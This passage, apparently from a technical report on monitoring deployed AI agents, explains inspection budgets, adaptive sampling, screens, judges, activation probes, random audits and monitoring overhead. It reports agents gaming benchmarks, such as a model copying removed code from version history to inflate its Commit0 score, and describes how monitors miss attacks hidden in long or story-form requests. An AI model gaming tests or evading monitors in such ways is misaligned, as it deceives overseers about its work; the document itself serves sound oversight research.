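That conclusion was wrong, and Bae published a correction in November. The true gain was between 1.1% and 1.6%, so luck explained between 30% and 56% of the apparent gain. The original analysis estimated the value of extra attempts by averaging over random orderings of the stored routes, and the search for a good division favored divisions that looked better than they were because of noise in those estimates. Splitting the data underestimated the gain, because half the routes could not show what was possible with all of them.

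The audit's other main result held after the correction. When half the problems were unlike those in training, two of the solvers gained 12% to 14%, and both ways of scoring produced similar results. The bias is therefore most likely to mislead an operator who is comparing plans that are nearly equally good.

An operator can reduce the noise by scoring all plans on the same sessions, as Bae did with the stored routes. Suppose the company compares its current plan, which checks 900 lookups and 1,640 file edits, with one that checks no lookups and 2,000 file edits. Both plans check every payment, and the second finds 2.7 more defects a day on average. If the company scores them on different days, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 11.5, and the company needs more than 70 days of traffic for each plan to be reasonably sure which is better. If it replays both on the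 same days, and the 2,000 file edits include the 1,640, the defects that both plans find cancel out. The standard deviation then falls to 2.1, and three days are enough.

The winning plan may still have scored well partly because of the particular sessions used in the search, so the company should test it on fresh ones. The company could search for a plan on last week's traffic and test the winner on this week's, which avoids splitting a small data set in half. It should test only the winner. Trying ten plans on the fresh sessions and keeping the best would be another search, and the best score would again be too high.

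### Learning defect rates during operation

Replaying traffic requires past verdicts, which a company doesn't have for a new agent. The company can instead learn the defect rates as it inspects and adjust its plan accordingly. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but must also try the others in case one is better.

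*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, handles this by choosing each option about as often as it is likely to be the best. The company starts by treating every defect rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After *h* defects in *n* checks, its estimate for a class becomes a Beta(1 + *h*, 1 + *n* − *h*) distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate is. Suppose its checks have produced these results:

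| Class | Checks | Defects | Distribution | Average rate | Defects per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lookups | 1,000 | 1 | Beta(2, 1,000) | 0.2% | 0.10 |
| B: file edits | 200 | 2 | Beta(3, 199) | 1.5% | 0.30 |
| C: payments | 200 | 10 | Beta(11, 191) | 5.4% | 0.54 |

To choose the next check, the program draws one possible defect rate at random from each distribution. It might draw 0.1% for lookups, 2.6% for file edits and 4.8% for payments. It then divides each rate by the cost of that type of check, which gives 0.05, 0.52 and 0.48 defects per dollar, and checks a file edit because that figure is the highest. If the edit is clean, the distribution for file edits becomes Beta(3, 200), and the program draws three new rates for the next check.

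With the figures in the table, file edits have the highest yield in about 14% of draws, and payments in nearly all the rest. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the program makes fewer checks in classes that are probably worse. Once it has checked all of the day's payments, it chooses between the other two classes.

The program favours lookups at first, because they are cheap to check and no results yet show that their defects are rare. After about 100 clean checks, which cost $2, the average yield of lookups falls below the true yield of payments. An operator with old inspection results could avoid this cost by starting from them.

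### How well adaptive rules have worked

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried Thompson sampling on the airline customer-service tests in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to help simulated customers. They had 824 recorded trials across 70 scenarios, and 24 of the scenarios had no failures. They gave each scenario an impact score, from 1 for a lookup to 5 for an irreversible action, and multiplied each random draw by it. For scenarios with few or no trials, their rule also used a prediction based on features such as whether the task involved a payment.

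They replayed the recorded trials in 30 random orders and used each rule to choose which scenario's next result to reveal. The table compares three of the rules by the impact-weighted failures they found, as a percentage of the most any rule could have found.

| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Risk-weighted greedy rule | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
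| Thompson sampling with predictions | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, equal division spent 34% of the budget on scenarios that never failed, while Thompson sampling spent 2.8%. The advantage shrank as the budget grew. By 700 trials, Thompson sampling was spending 23% on these scenarios because it had already drawn most of the recorded failures from the others.

The greedy rule chose a scenario at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the one with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate. It did almost as well as Thompson sampling at 50 trials and slightly better at 100, though that difference could be due to chance. An operator could reasonably start with the greedy rule, since it is simpler.

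Live traffic is harder to learn from than the tests replayed in this experiment. A customer's session happens once and can't be run again after it fails, so an operator can learn only about groups of similar sessions. Failures were also more common in the tests. Equal division found about 22 in 50 trials, while a random sample of 50 sessions from the running example would have an 11% chance of containing at least one defect. Adaptive rules would therefore take much longer on live traffic to identify the classes that need more inspection.

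Having information at the start can matter more than the choice of rule. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae replayed stored attempts at mathematics, programming and proof problems. When Thompson sampling started from a related model's past results on the same problems, it raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Without those past results, none of the adaptive rules beat taking the unsolved problems in turn. Using either of two alternatives to Thompson sampling made little difference.

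The negative result applies most directly when an operator is choosing among individual sessions or accounts it knows nothing about. The example company is in a better position because it can learn something about thousands of similar sessions from a few hundred checks of a class.

Collecting early information also uses part of the budget. In the routing audit, Bae tried a version in which the solvers made 20 attempts on each problem before deciding how to divide the rest. With those attempts included, the gain on the mixed problems fell from about 12% to between 3% and 5%. On problems that were all of the familiar kind, one solver did 3% worse than with an equal division. An operator whose classes hardly differ could lose in the same way by using part of the budget to learn how they differ.

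Adaptive rules can also improve estimates. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many test prompts a system would pass with at least a chosen probability. Its method repeatedly runs the prompt whose next result would reduce the uncertainty most. On two small agent benchmarks, with 15 and 27 tasks, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than dividing the runs equally among the prompts. It gained little on a set of harmful requests, which the model refused almost every time.

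The same approach can help when a judge gives different scores to the same answer on repeat readings. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) assigned more readings to answers with more variable scores. This reduced the largest error across the answers, compared with giving each the same number of readings. In effect, their method learns the standard deviations needed for Neyman's allocation as it runs.

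### How adaptive sampling biases later estimates

An adaptive rule tends to stop checking a class after a run of good results, even if the results were lucky. Suppose the company checks 100 file edits, stops if they are all clean, and checks 900 more if any are defective. If the true defect rate is 1%, the first 100 are all clean 37% of the time, and the company records a rate of zero. Averaged over all outcomes, its estimate is 0.67%, a third too low. A run of bad luck distorts the estimate less, because the further checks bring it back toward the true rate.

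A floor limits this bias by keeping the checks going. With a floor of 1%, the company checks at least 90 file edits a day. Even after a clean start, it would complete the other 900 checks within ten days, and its estimate would then be right on average.

The company can also avoid the bias by setting each day's sampling rates that morning from earlier results, then drawing sessions at random within each class. Each day's weighted estimate is then unbiased, and so is a simple average of the daily estimates. Adding up the raw counts for the month would bring the bias back, because the company would do more checks after days with many defects. This method also needs a floor on each class's sampling rate.

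Tax authorities face the same conflict between finding violations and measuring them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and separately audits suspicious returns to recover money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one programme could do both. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield recovered a lot of money but produced badly biased estimates of total unreported tax. Including even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee eliminating it.

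Their own method groups returns by predicted risk and samples the riskier groups more often, with known probabilities. Inverse-probability weighting then gives an unbiased estimate. The method recovered about as much money as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more. A minimum sampling probability for each group limits this variation.

Standard error calculations can also be wrong under adaptive sampling, because many assume a sample size fixed in advance. Kher and colleagues point out that a Bayesian estimate stays valid when earlier results determine what to check next. If a company checks 100 file edits and finds no defects, a Beta distribution with the same starting point as before puts the defect rate below 2.9% with 95% probability, regardless of why the company stopped checking. The estimate still depends on that starting point and assumes the defect rate stays constant.

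A prompt with no recorded failures can still fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, generated five responses to each of 5,694 prompts with a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and found no failures for 4,923 of the prompts. In a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 failed at least once. That figure may be too high, because their automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of responses, and one false alarm among 150 responses is enough to count a prompt as having a hidden failure.

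They also trained a program to predict which of the clean prompts would fail later. The 10% it rated riskiest contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B. The predictions were useful for directing extra checks, but about three-quarters or more of the hidden failures were among the other 90% of prompts.

Even with a floor, an adaptive rule can react slowly if it gives old results full weight. Suppose the company has checked 27,000 lookups over a month and found 27 defects. The faulty update then raises the defect rate for lookups from 0.1% to 2%. At 900 checks a day, the average yield recorded for lookups would take six days to exceed that of file edits. If the company counted only the last seven days of results, this would take two days. The shorter record makes ordinary estimates less precise, so the company could use it to choose checks and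 keep the full record for studying long-term trends.

### Choosing a method

No published study appears to compare exact, greedy, random and adaptive methods for allocating checks on live agent traffic. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's replay comes closest, but it includes neither an exact solver that plans from estimated rates nor a random search over whole plans. The advice in the table is therefore based mainly on the mathematics and results from other fields.

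| Situation | Method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has good estimates of defect rates and costs, and can write down the value of a plan | Exact solver | Wrong rates lead to a wrong plan, so test how much the plan changes with them |
| Extra checks add less and less value, or the exact problem is too large | Greedy rule | It can choose badly when costs differ widely or checks are useful only together |
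| The operator can score plans only by replay, or checks interact in complicated ways | Random search, then simulated annealing or evolutionary search if it leaves room for improvement | The winning score is too high, so test the winner on fresh sessions |
| Defect rates are unknown or changing, and verdicts arrive quickly | Thompson sampling or a risk-weighted greedy rule, with a floor | Later estimates need the sampling probabilities, and old results can delay a response |

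## Screening all traffic cheaply and examining a part closely

The plans so far have mostly treated all sessions in a class alike. A screen can separate them further by selecting sessions for the judge, which in turn selects the ones people see. Each stage costs more per session than the one before but handles far fewer sessions.

### What staged checking costs and catches

Suppose the screen costs *k* per session, the judge costs *c*, and the screen flags a share φ of all sessions. The average cost per session, leaving out people's time, is

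*k* + φ*c*

Let *s*₁ be the chance that the screen flags a defective session, *s*₂ the chance that the judge then flags it too, and *s*₃ the chance that a person then confirms it. The chance that the defect gets through all three stages to a confirmed finding is

*s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃

Since no probability exceeds one, the whole system can never catch a larger share of defects than *s*₁.

The screen in the running example costs $0.001 a session and flags 40% of defects. Suppose it also flags 1% of clean sessions. Running it on all 100,000 sessions costs $100 and flags 92 of the 230 defects, along with 998 clean sessions. The judge can check all 1,090 for about $28. If it detects 90% of the defects among them, the company catches 83 defects a day for $128. Spending the same $128 on the judge alone, starting with payments, would catch about 50.

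The later stages never receive the 138 defects that the screen misses, so a perfect judge would raise the number caught only from 83 to 92. A screen that flagged 60% of defects, with no more false alarms, would raise it to 124.

An operator can't calculate the catch rate by testing each stage separately and multiplying the results. The screen tends to flag obvious defects, which may also be easy for the judge to catch, so *s*₂ may be higher than the judge's score on an ordinary mixture of defects. The clean sessions that the screen flags also look more suspicious than most, so the judge will probably raise more false alarms on them. A safer method is to put test cases through the whole sequence and count how many reach a person. This is one of the figures GovAI wants companies to publish.

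In the example, screening costs more than three times as much as judging. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), a study of attacks on websites, gives a rule for finding which stage costs more. If the second stage examines a share *b* of traffic, it costs more than the first when one examination costs more than 1/*b* screenings. The company's judge reads about 1.1% of sessions, so the threshold is 92 screenings. One reading by the judge costs only about as much as 26 screenings, so the company would gain more from a cheaper screen than from a cheaper judge.

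### False alarms when defects are rare

The screen makes a mistake on only 1% of clean sessions, yet it raises about 11 false alarms for every defect it flags. This happens because clean sessions outnumber defective ones by more than 400 to one. If a share *p* of sessions are defective, and the screen flags a share *s* of defective sessions and a share *f* of clean ones, the share of its flags that are correct is

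*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For the company's traffic this is 8.4%. The figure depends heavily on *p*, so the same screen performs very differently in the three classes.

| Class | Defects flagged | Clean sessions flagged | False alarms per defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lookups | 36 | 899 | 25 |
| B: file edits | 36 | 89 | 2.5 |
| C: payments | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 92 | 998 | 11 |

Most screens produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a session is flagged. A lower threshold catches more defects and raises more false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold would flag 60% of defects and 5% of clean sessions. Using it for all traffic would produce 36 false alarms per defect and raise the total cost to about $224, which is over budget. Using it only for payments would flag ten more defects for about $5.

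The judge's main benefit is saving reviewers' time. At ten minutes per session, reviewers would need 182 hours a day to read everything the screen flags. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of the clean sessions it receives, it would pass on 83 defects and 30 false alarms, which would take 19 hours a day to read. If it wrongly flagged 20% of those clean sessions because they look suspicious, reviewers would need 47 hours a day.

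### Fixed rules

A fixed rule flags a session that contains a listed pattern, such as a command that deletes a database. Rules cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why a rule flagged a session. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 such patterns, drawn from public security rules, on coding-agent sessions. Language models wrote the sessions, basing them on real security incidents. The main test had 108 sessions with a violation, such as copying secrets to an outside server, and 108 clean ones.

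| Monitor | Violations caught | Clean sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed rules | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Rules first, then the judge | 75.9% | 44.4% |

The rules raised so many false alarms that their catch rate was little better than chance. A monitor that flagged 78% of sessions at random would also catch 78% of violations. On average, the rules raised their first alarm five steps before the violation, in response to ordinary code. Such early alarms matter most for an inline check, which would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong. A judge that reads the whole session afterwards can still find the violation.

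Felicia and colleagues also calculated what share of alarms would be correct if 8.1% of sessions contained a violation, a rate they consider realistic. They got 60% for the judge and 9% for the rules. At the running example's defect rate of 0.23%, the same formula gives about 4% for the judge and 0.3% for the rules. A monitor that classifies 95% of sessions correctly in a balanced test can therefore produce mostly false alarms in use, if violations are this rare.

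Combining the rules with the judge cut the judge's cost by 74.2%, because the rules settled that share of steps on their own. But the combination caught fewer violations than either the rules or the judge alone. The rules could clear a step or raise an alarm without the judge, so their missed violations and false alarms became final. An operator can avoid the screen's false alarms by using it only to refer sessions to the judge and letting only the judge raise alarms. Violations that the screen clears would still be missed.

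These rates may not hold for other traffic. On a larger set of sessions, from the same templates Felicia and colleagues had used to develop the rules, the rules flagged 18.6% of clean sessions and the judge flagged 36.4%. Which monitor raised more false alarms depended on the test set. Felicia and colleagues consider the smaller set the fairer test, but an operator should measure both rates on its own sessions before relying on either.

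### Signals of a session going badly

Some screens look for signs of trouble instead of forbidden actions. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) describes a system that detects these signs with simple text and pattern matching, without calling a model. It checks whether the customer rephrased a request, corrected the agent or asked for a human, and whether a tool call failed or was repeated without progress. It also looks for thanks and confirmations, because developers can learn from sessions that went well.

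They tested the signals on recorded sessions from τ-bench, the benchmark of simulated customer service that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used. They used the signals to choose 100 sessions, drew 100 from those with at least ten customer messages, and drew 100 at random. Three annotators, who did not know how each session had been chosen, decided whether it gave a developer a plausible idea for improving the agent.

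By majority vote, 82% of the sessions chosen using signals were informative, compared with 74% of the long sessions and 54% of the random ones. Signals were clearly better than random selection, but their advantage over the length filter could be due to chance (*p* = 0.232). They seemed most useful for sessions in which the agent had completed its task. In that group, 67% of the sessions chosen using signals were informative, compared with 50% for the length filter and 41% for random selection.

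It is hard to predict from this result how much signals would help find rare defects. More than half of the randomly selected sessions were informative, so even a perfect method could have done only 1.85 times as well as random selection. Signals did 1.52 times as well. "Informative" sessions included inefficient and exemplary ones as well as failures, and the annotators agreed only moderately about which sessions qualified. The test measured how many of the selected sessions were informative, but not how many informative sessions the signals missed.

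Chen and colleagues acknowledge that signals will not detect a session that runs smoothly but gets the facts wrong. If the shop's agent refunds the kettle to the wrong account and the customer says thank you before checking the bank balance, the thanks will appear in the trace as a sign of success. Signals are a cheap way to find frustrated customers and stuck agents, but the company needs another screen for errors that go unnoticed during the session.

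### Probes on a model's activations

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The model computes them anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe. An operator needs access to the model's internals to use a probe, and companies that rent a model from a provider usually don't have that access.

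In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The training examples were artificial, and the probes were tested on six other datasets. The probes used about a millionth of the computation of the language models they were compared with. When each was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

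The probe's rates are close to those of the screen in the running example, although the probe was used to detect something different. If the company could replace its $100 screen with a nearly free one of the same quality, the judge could read all the remaining payments for $97 and catch 27 more defects.

McKenzie and colleagues then combined the two methods by sending the language model only the conversations the probe was least certain about. This was as accurate as using the language model on every conversation, at a third to a half of the cost. In one case, a model did as well reading 40% of the conversations as it did reading all of them. The combination was slightly less accurate than the most accurate language model but cost much less.

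An operator should adapt the researchers' selection rule before using it. The researchers sent on the conversations with scores nearest the median, which worked because half of their test conversations were high-stakes and the median fell near the boundary between those and the rest. In the running example, only 0.23% of sessions are defective, so a session with a median score is almost certainly clean. The company should instead send the judge the sessions with the highest scores.

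Google DeepMind has deployed similar probes to detect people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. In tests reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair made fewer errors than either alone, with Flash reading about 8% of requests. Kramár and colleagues estimate that such a pair can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide and most overlap. Their error score also weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a good score is stronger evidence of few false alarms than of few missed attacks.

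A probe that averages its score over the whole text missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long requests, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Kramár and colleagues cut the miss rate to 3% with a probe that scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest result. That probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. Agent sessions are often long, so an operator should test a probe on full-length sessions. These probes also covered only users' requests, and an agent can misbehave after an innocent request.

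### Comparing groups of agents

Rules, and classifiers trained on examples, find the kinds of defect that someone has already described. *Hodoscope*, a tool by Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), helps people find other kinds. It compares groups of agents, such as two models that attempt the same tasks, and highlights actions that are much more common in one group.

The tool splits each session into single actions. A language model summarises each action in general terms, so that searches for a function in different programs get similar summaries. A second model turns the summaries into lists of numbers, which the tool uses to place the actions on a map, with similar ones close together. It colours the areas where one group has more actions than the others. A reviewer opens a few actions from the coloured areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

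Zhong and colleagues used it on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. The map showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, often consulted the project's version history. The history still contained the original code, and the model was copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed this, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

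A judge might have missed this. In a similar benchmark, an agent used the version history to find the answer. When the researchers showed this to Claude Opus 4.6, the model described the action as routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report on the exploit.

To measure how much reviewer time *Hodoscope* saves, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would examine before reaching the first confirmed case of misconduct. On three benchmarks, the average was between one and four actions with *Hodoscope* and between six and 91 with random selection. This is a 6- to 23-fold reduction for finding the first case, but it doesn't show what share of all misconduct a reviewer would find.

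The method needs a suitable comparison group, and it reveals little if both groups misbehave equally often. Very rare misconduct may not form a visible cluster, whereas the agents in the Commit0 work and the two other tests repeated the same trick many times. The summaries could also hide some defects, such as a refund to the wrong account. Summarising each action takes a call to a language model, so a company would probably run the comparison on a sample, for instance after replacing the agent's model.

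Once reviewers have found a new kind of misconduct, they can describe it in the judge's instructions. Zhong and colleagues added six examples to a judge's instructions. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this raised the share of cheating sessions that GPT-4.1 caught from 36% to 44%, but lowered the share that the stronger GPT-5.4-mini caught from 86% to 58%, possibly because it concentrated on the examples. An operator should therefore test the judge again after adding to its instructions.

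### Defects the screen was not trained on

Kisielewicz and colleagues measured how trained screens handle an unfamiliar kind of attack. They took real requests to websites, inserted known attacks into some of them, and trained several screens on all but one of seven attack families. Each screen could refer 5% of harmless requests to a slower second stage. It closed every request it did not refer, and closed requests were not examined again.

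The losses were largest for path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the folder a website is supposed to share. The table gives the proportion of these attacks that three trained screens referred.

| Screen | Path traversal in its training data | Path traversal left out |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya, a small classifier trained further on attacks | 99.3% | 31.1% |
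| A model that counts short strings of characters | 97.3% | 2.1% |

The screens often assigned high confidence to wrong answers. Across ten training runs, ModernBERT gave between 37% and 60% of the unfamiliar attacks less than a 5% probability of being attacks. A system that refers only uncertain cases for closer examination, as the probe systems do, could therefore miss many of these attacks. The results also varied by family, and ModernBERT nearly matched the best screen on four of the seven. A screen that does well on several unfamiliar kinds of defect may therefore do poorly on another.

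Screens that the researchers had not trained on these attacks performed better. Jev and Clef, two commercial models that answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, referred at least 97.6% of every attack family. The attacks are public, so the models' original training data may have included them. Jev also referred all nine attacks that became public after its release, though nine is a small sample. A widely used set of fixed rules referred between 81% and 100% of each family, so rules can work well where attacks have recognisable forms.

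A first stage limits what later stages can catch, as adding the rules in front of Jev shows. The rules forwarded the fifth of traffic that looked most suspicious, which avoided most of the calls to Jev. The combination referred 73% of attacks from 2025 and 2026, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It referred only 29% of the attacks that bypass a login, because many of these look like ordinary requests and the rules gave most of them a score of zero.

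Kisielewicz and colleagues also found that a test can make a screen look better than it is. In 62 attack requests, they replaced only the harmful part with an ordinary value. Jev still referred 37% of these harmless copies. A version of ModernBERT trained on older attacks referred 99% of recent attacks but also 89% of the harmless copies, so it had mostly learned to recognize requests from an attack-testing tool. A company that tests its screen with synthetic attacks should include harmless sessions in the same format.

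Web requests are much shorter and simpler than agent sessions, so the percentages will differ for agents. But an agent operator faces the same difficulty if it trains a screen on past defects, such as wrong payments, and the agent then starts tampering with files.

### Checking traffic that the screen has passed

If the judge reads only flagged sessions, the company never learns what the screen misses. The judge would confirm about 83 defects a day whether the screen missed 138 others or none. If the agent began to fail in a way the screen could not detect, the daily figures would not change. The company can find out only by also checking a random sample of the sessions the screen passed.

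The layered monitoring system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 includes such a check. A random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer is reviewed anyway. Activity that the first layer flags goes to the company's investigative agent.

Having the judge read 5% of unflagged sessions would cost the example company $116 a day and bring the daily total to $244. A 3% sample would cost $70 and bring the total to $198, which just fits the budget. That sample would contain about 2,970 sessions and about four defects that the screen missed.

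The company can use these to estimate the screen's catch rate. Suppose that over a month people confirm 2,484 defects among the flagged sessions and 112 in the random sample. Each defect in the sample stands for 1/0.03, or about 33, so the company estimates that the screen missed 3,733. The screen's catch rate is then

2,484 / (2,484 + 3,733) = 40%

Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure probably lies between 36% and 45%. An estimate from one day's results would be far less reliable. It would be 55% if the sample happened to contain two confirmed defects and 26% if it contained seven.

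The judge's own misses cancel out of this calculation if it recognises the same share of defects in both groups. If it recognises a smaller share of the defects that the screen missed, the estimate will be too high. This is quite likely when the screen and the judge are similar models, because both may miss defects in the same sessions.

People would also have to review the sampled sessions that the judge flags. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the judge would wrongly flag about 89 sessions each day while finding about four real defects. Reading these cases would take more than 15 hours. The company could reduce this work by having people read a random half of the flagged sessions and counting each confirmed defect twice, but this would make the estimate less precise.

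A random sample is especially useful for finding a kind of defect that the screen never flags. If 20 such defects occur each day, a 3% sample has a 46% chance of including at least one in a day and a 99% chance within a week. A defect that occurs only once has a 3% chance of being sampled.

The company can train the screen on the misses it finds, but it should then measure the new version on fresh sessions, since the screen may have learned to recognise the old ones. The company should also check the flagged sessions that the judge clears. In the example, the judge clears about 977 a day, nine of them defective. If people read a random 5% of the cleared sessions, they would read about 49 a day and find a defective one roughly every other day.

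## Measuring the delay and computing cost that monitoring adds

The company's $200 a day pays for the judge, but recording a session also takes processor time, and an inline check keeps the customer waiting. Engineers call the extra delay, computing and money the *overhead* of monitoring. Published figures range from less than 0.5% to more than 700%, because researchers have recorded different things and measured overhead in different ways. An operator therefore needs to measure the overhead on its own system.

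### Comparing runs with and without monitoring

The company can't reliably measure the delay by turning monitoring off on Monday, turning it on for Tuesday and comparing the average session times. Tuesday's customers might make harder requests, or the machines might be busier. Monitoring often adds only a few per cent to session time, and two ordinary days can easily differ by more than that.

A better test replays the same recorded sessions with monitoring on and off. Before doing so, the company should replay them twice with monitoring off. Any difference between these two identical arms comes from chance or from a fault in the test, so it gives an idea of how small an effect the test can detect. Suppose the company gets these results:

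| | Unmonitored, first arm | Unmonitored, second arm | Monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median session time | 20.0 s | 20.1 s | 20.7 s |
| 99th percentile of session time | 62 s | 66 s | 67 s |
| Sessions completed per hour at full load | 1,000 | 995 | 960 |
| Computing cost per session | 5.00 cents | 5.02 cents | 5.20 cents |

The median rose by about 3%, far more than the difference between the identical arms, so monitoring probably does slow a typical session. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of sessions finish, is harder to interpret because the identical arms differed by four seconds and the monitored arm was only one second above the higher of the two. The company needs more sessions to tell whether monitoring slows the slowest ones. It should also repeat the identical comparison several times, since two arms can agree by chance.

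Monitoring raised the cost per session by about 0.19 cents. At 100,000 sessions a day, that adds $190, nearly as much as the whole inspection budget.

Replaying the same sessions with and without monitoring makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose session times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and monitoring adds 0.6 seconds. If the company used different sessions in each arm, it would need about 4,400 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the delay. If it replayed the same sessions in both arms, and the difference within each pair had a standard deviation of one second, it would need only 22 pairs.

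Measuring the 99th percentile takes more sessions, because only one session in a hundred is slower than that. With 1,000 sessions, the measured value could easily fall anywhere between the true 98.4th and 99.6th percentiles. With 10,000, the range narrows to the 98.8th through 99.2nd.

Agent sessions are hard to replay. The shop's agent must not issue the kettle refund again, so the test has to replace the agent's tools with stand-ins that return the recorded answers after the recorded delays. The model may also choose different steps the second time. If the company runs the model itself, it can make the model reproduce the recorded text, which takes about the same computation as writing it from scratch. A company that rents its model may not be able to do this, but it can compare the time per step instead, using many more sessions to average out the differences.

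Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, measured the delay added by an inline check on the text a model writes. ADTGuard checks every token (a word or part of a word) before releasing it. The researchers timed 380 matched pairs of requests, one with the check on and one with it off, and ran both requests in each pair on the same graphics processor (GPU). They discarded the warm-up requests, which can be slower than later ones. In the main test, the model read 1,000 tokens and wrote 1,024. The check raised the average time from 19.32 seconds to 21.71, an increase of 12.36%.

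The pairs came from 20 prompts, each repeated several times. Repeated timings of the same prompt tend to be similar, so the researchers based their margin of error on the 20 prompts rather than treating every timing as independent. The delay was 2.33 milliseconds per token (95% confidence interval 2.32 to 2.34). This estimate is for one model on one type of GPU, and another operator's figure could be quite different.

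Wei and colleagues also kept the output the same in both halves of each pair. ADTGuard normally stops the model when it raises an alarm, but during the test it only calculated the risk and let the model continue. Otherwise, the alarms would have shortened some responses and made the check look faster than it was. If alarms had stopped a fifth of the responses halfway through, for example, the 12% overhead would have looked like about 1%.

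This kind of test measures only the time spent on checking. Customers also experience what happens after an alarm, such as the agent retrying a blocked refund. An operator should therefore run a second test with blocking switched on and report the two results separately.

### Why the average hides long delays

Suppose every request takes two seconds, and the company adds a 600-millisecond check to 5% of them. The mean rises by 30 milliseconds, or 1.5%. The median does not change, but the 99th percentile rises from 2.0 seconds to 2.6, an increase of 30%. A manager who looked only at the mean would conclude that the check added almost no delay, even though one request in 20 took noticeably longer.

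Real request times vary, so the effect on the 99th percentile depends on which requests the company checks. The percentile can rise by close to the full 600 milliseconds if the checked requests were already slow, but it may not move if they were quick enough to stay out of the slowest 1% after the delay. In a paired replay, the company can avoid this problem by also reporting the delay added to each request, for example that 5% of requests took 600 milliseconds longer and the rest were not delayed.

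Reporting each class separately helps for the same reason. Payments make up only 1% of the company's sessions, so an inline check could delay every payment session without changing the median or the 99th percentile for all traffic.

Delays also accumulate over a session. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of a check, 64% of sessions include at least one, and the average session takes 0.6 seconds longer. An operator that measured only individual steps would report no delay for 95% of them, even though most customers had waited for a check.

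*LatencyPrism* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse problem, in which the total time hides delays within a request. A model produces a response in hundreds of small steps, so a pause in the middle hardly affects the average, but the customer still sees the text stop. For a chat agent, the company should therefore measure the time to the first token and the gaps between tokens as well as the total time. In the main test, ADTGuard increased the total time by 12% but the wait for the first token by 23%, from 104 milliseconds to 127. Timing within the response matters less for a tool call, because the tool cannot start until the model has written the whole call.

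### When monitoring and agents share machines

A judge that shares machines with the agents can make their requests wait. The simplest model of this has one machine that handles requests one at a time. Let *S* be the average time it takes to process a request, and ρ the share of the time it is busy. If requests arrive at random and processing times vary in a particular way (an exponential distribution), a new request finds on average ρ/(1 − ρ) others ahead of it, including the one in progress. Each takes *S*, and then the new request takes *S* itself. The average time in the system is therefore

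*S*ρ/(1 − ρ) + *S* = *S*/(1 − ρ)

If processing takes two seconds and the machine is busy 70% of the time, a request spends 6.7 seconds in the system on average. If monitoring adds a tenth to the machine's work, the load rises to 77% and the average time rises by 30%, to 8.7 seconds. In this model every percentile grows in the same proportion, so the 99th percentile rises from about 31 seconds to 40.

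This calculation assumes that the extra work arrives as separate jobs, such as readings by a judge, that take as long as the agents' own requests. If monitoring instead makes every request take 10% longer to process, *S* also increases and the delay is longer. The table gives the increase in average time for both cases when monitoring adds 10% to the work.

| Load before | Load after | Extra work as separate jobs | Every request takes 10% longer |
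|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 4% | 15% |
| 50% | 55% | 11% | 22% |
| 70% | 77% | 30% | 43% |
| 80% | 88% | 67% | 83% |
| 90% | 99% | 900% | 1,000% |

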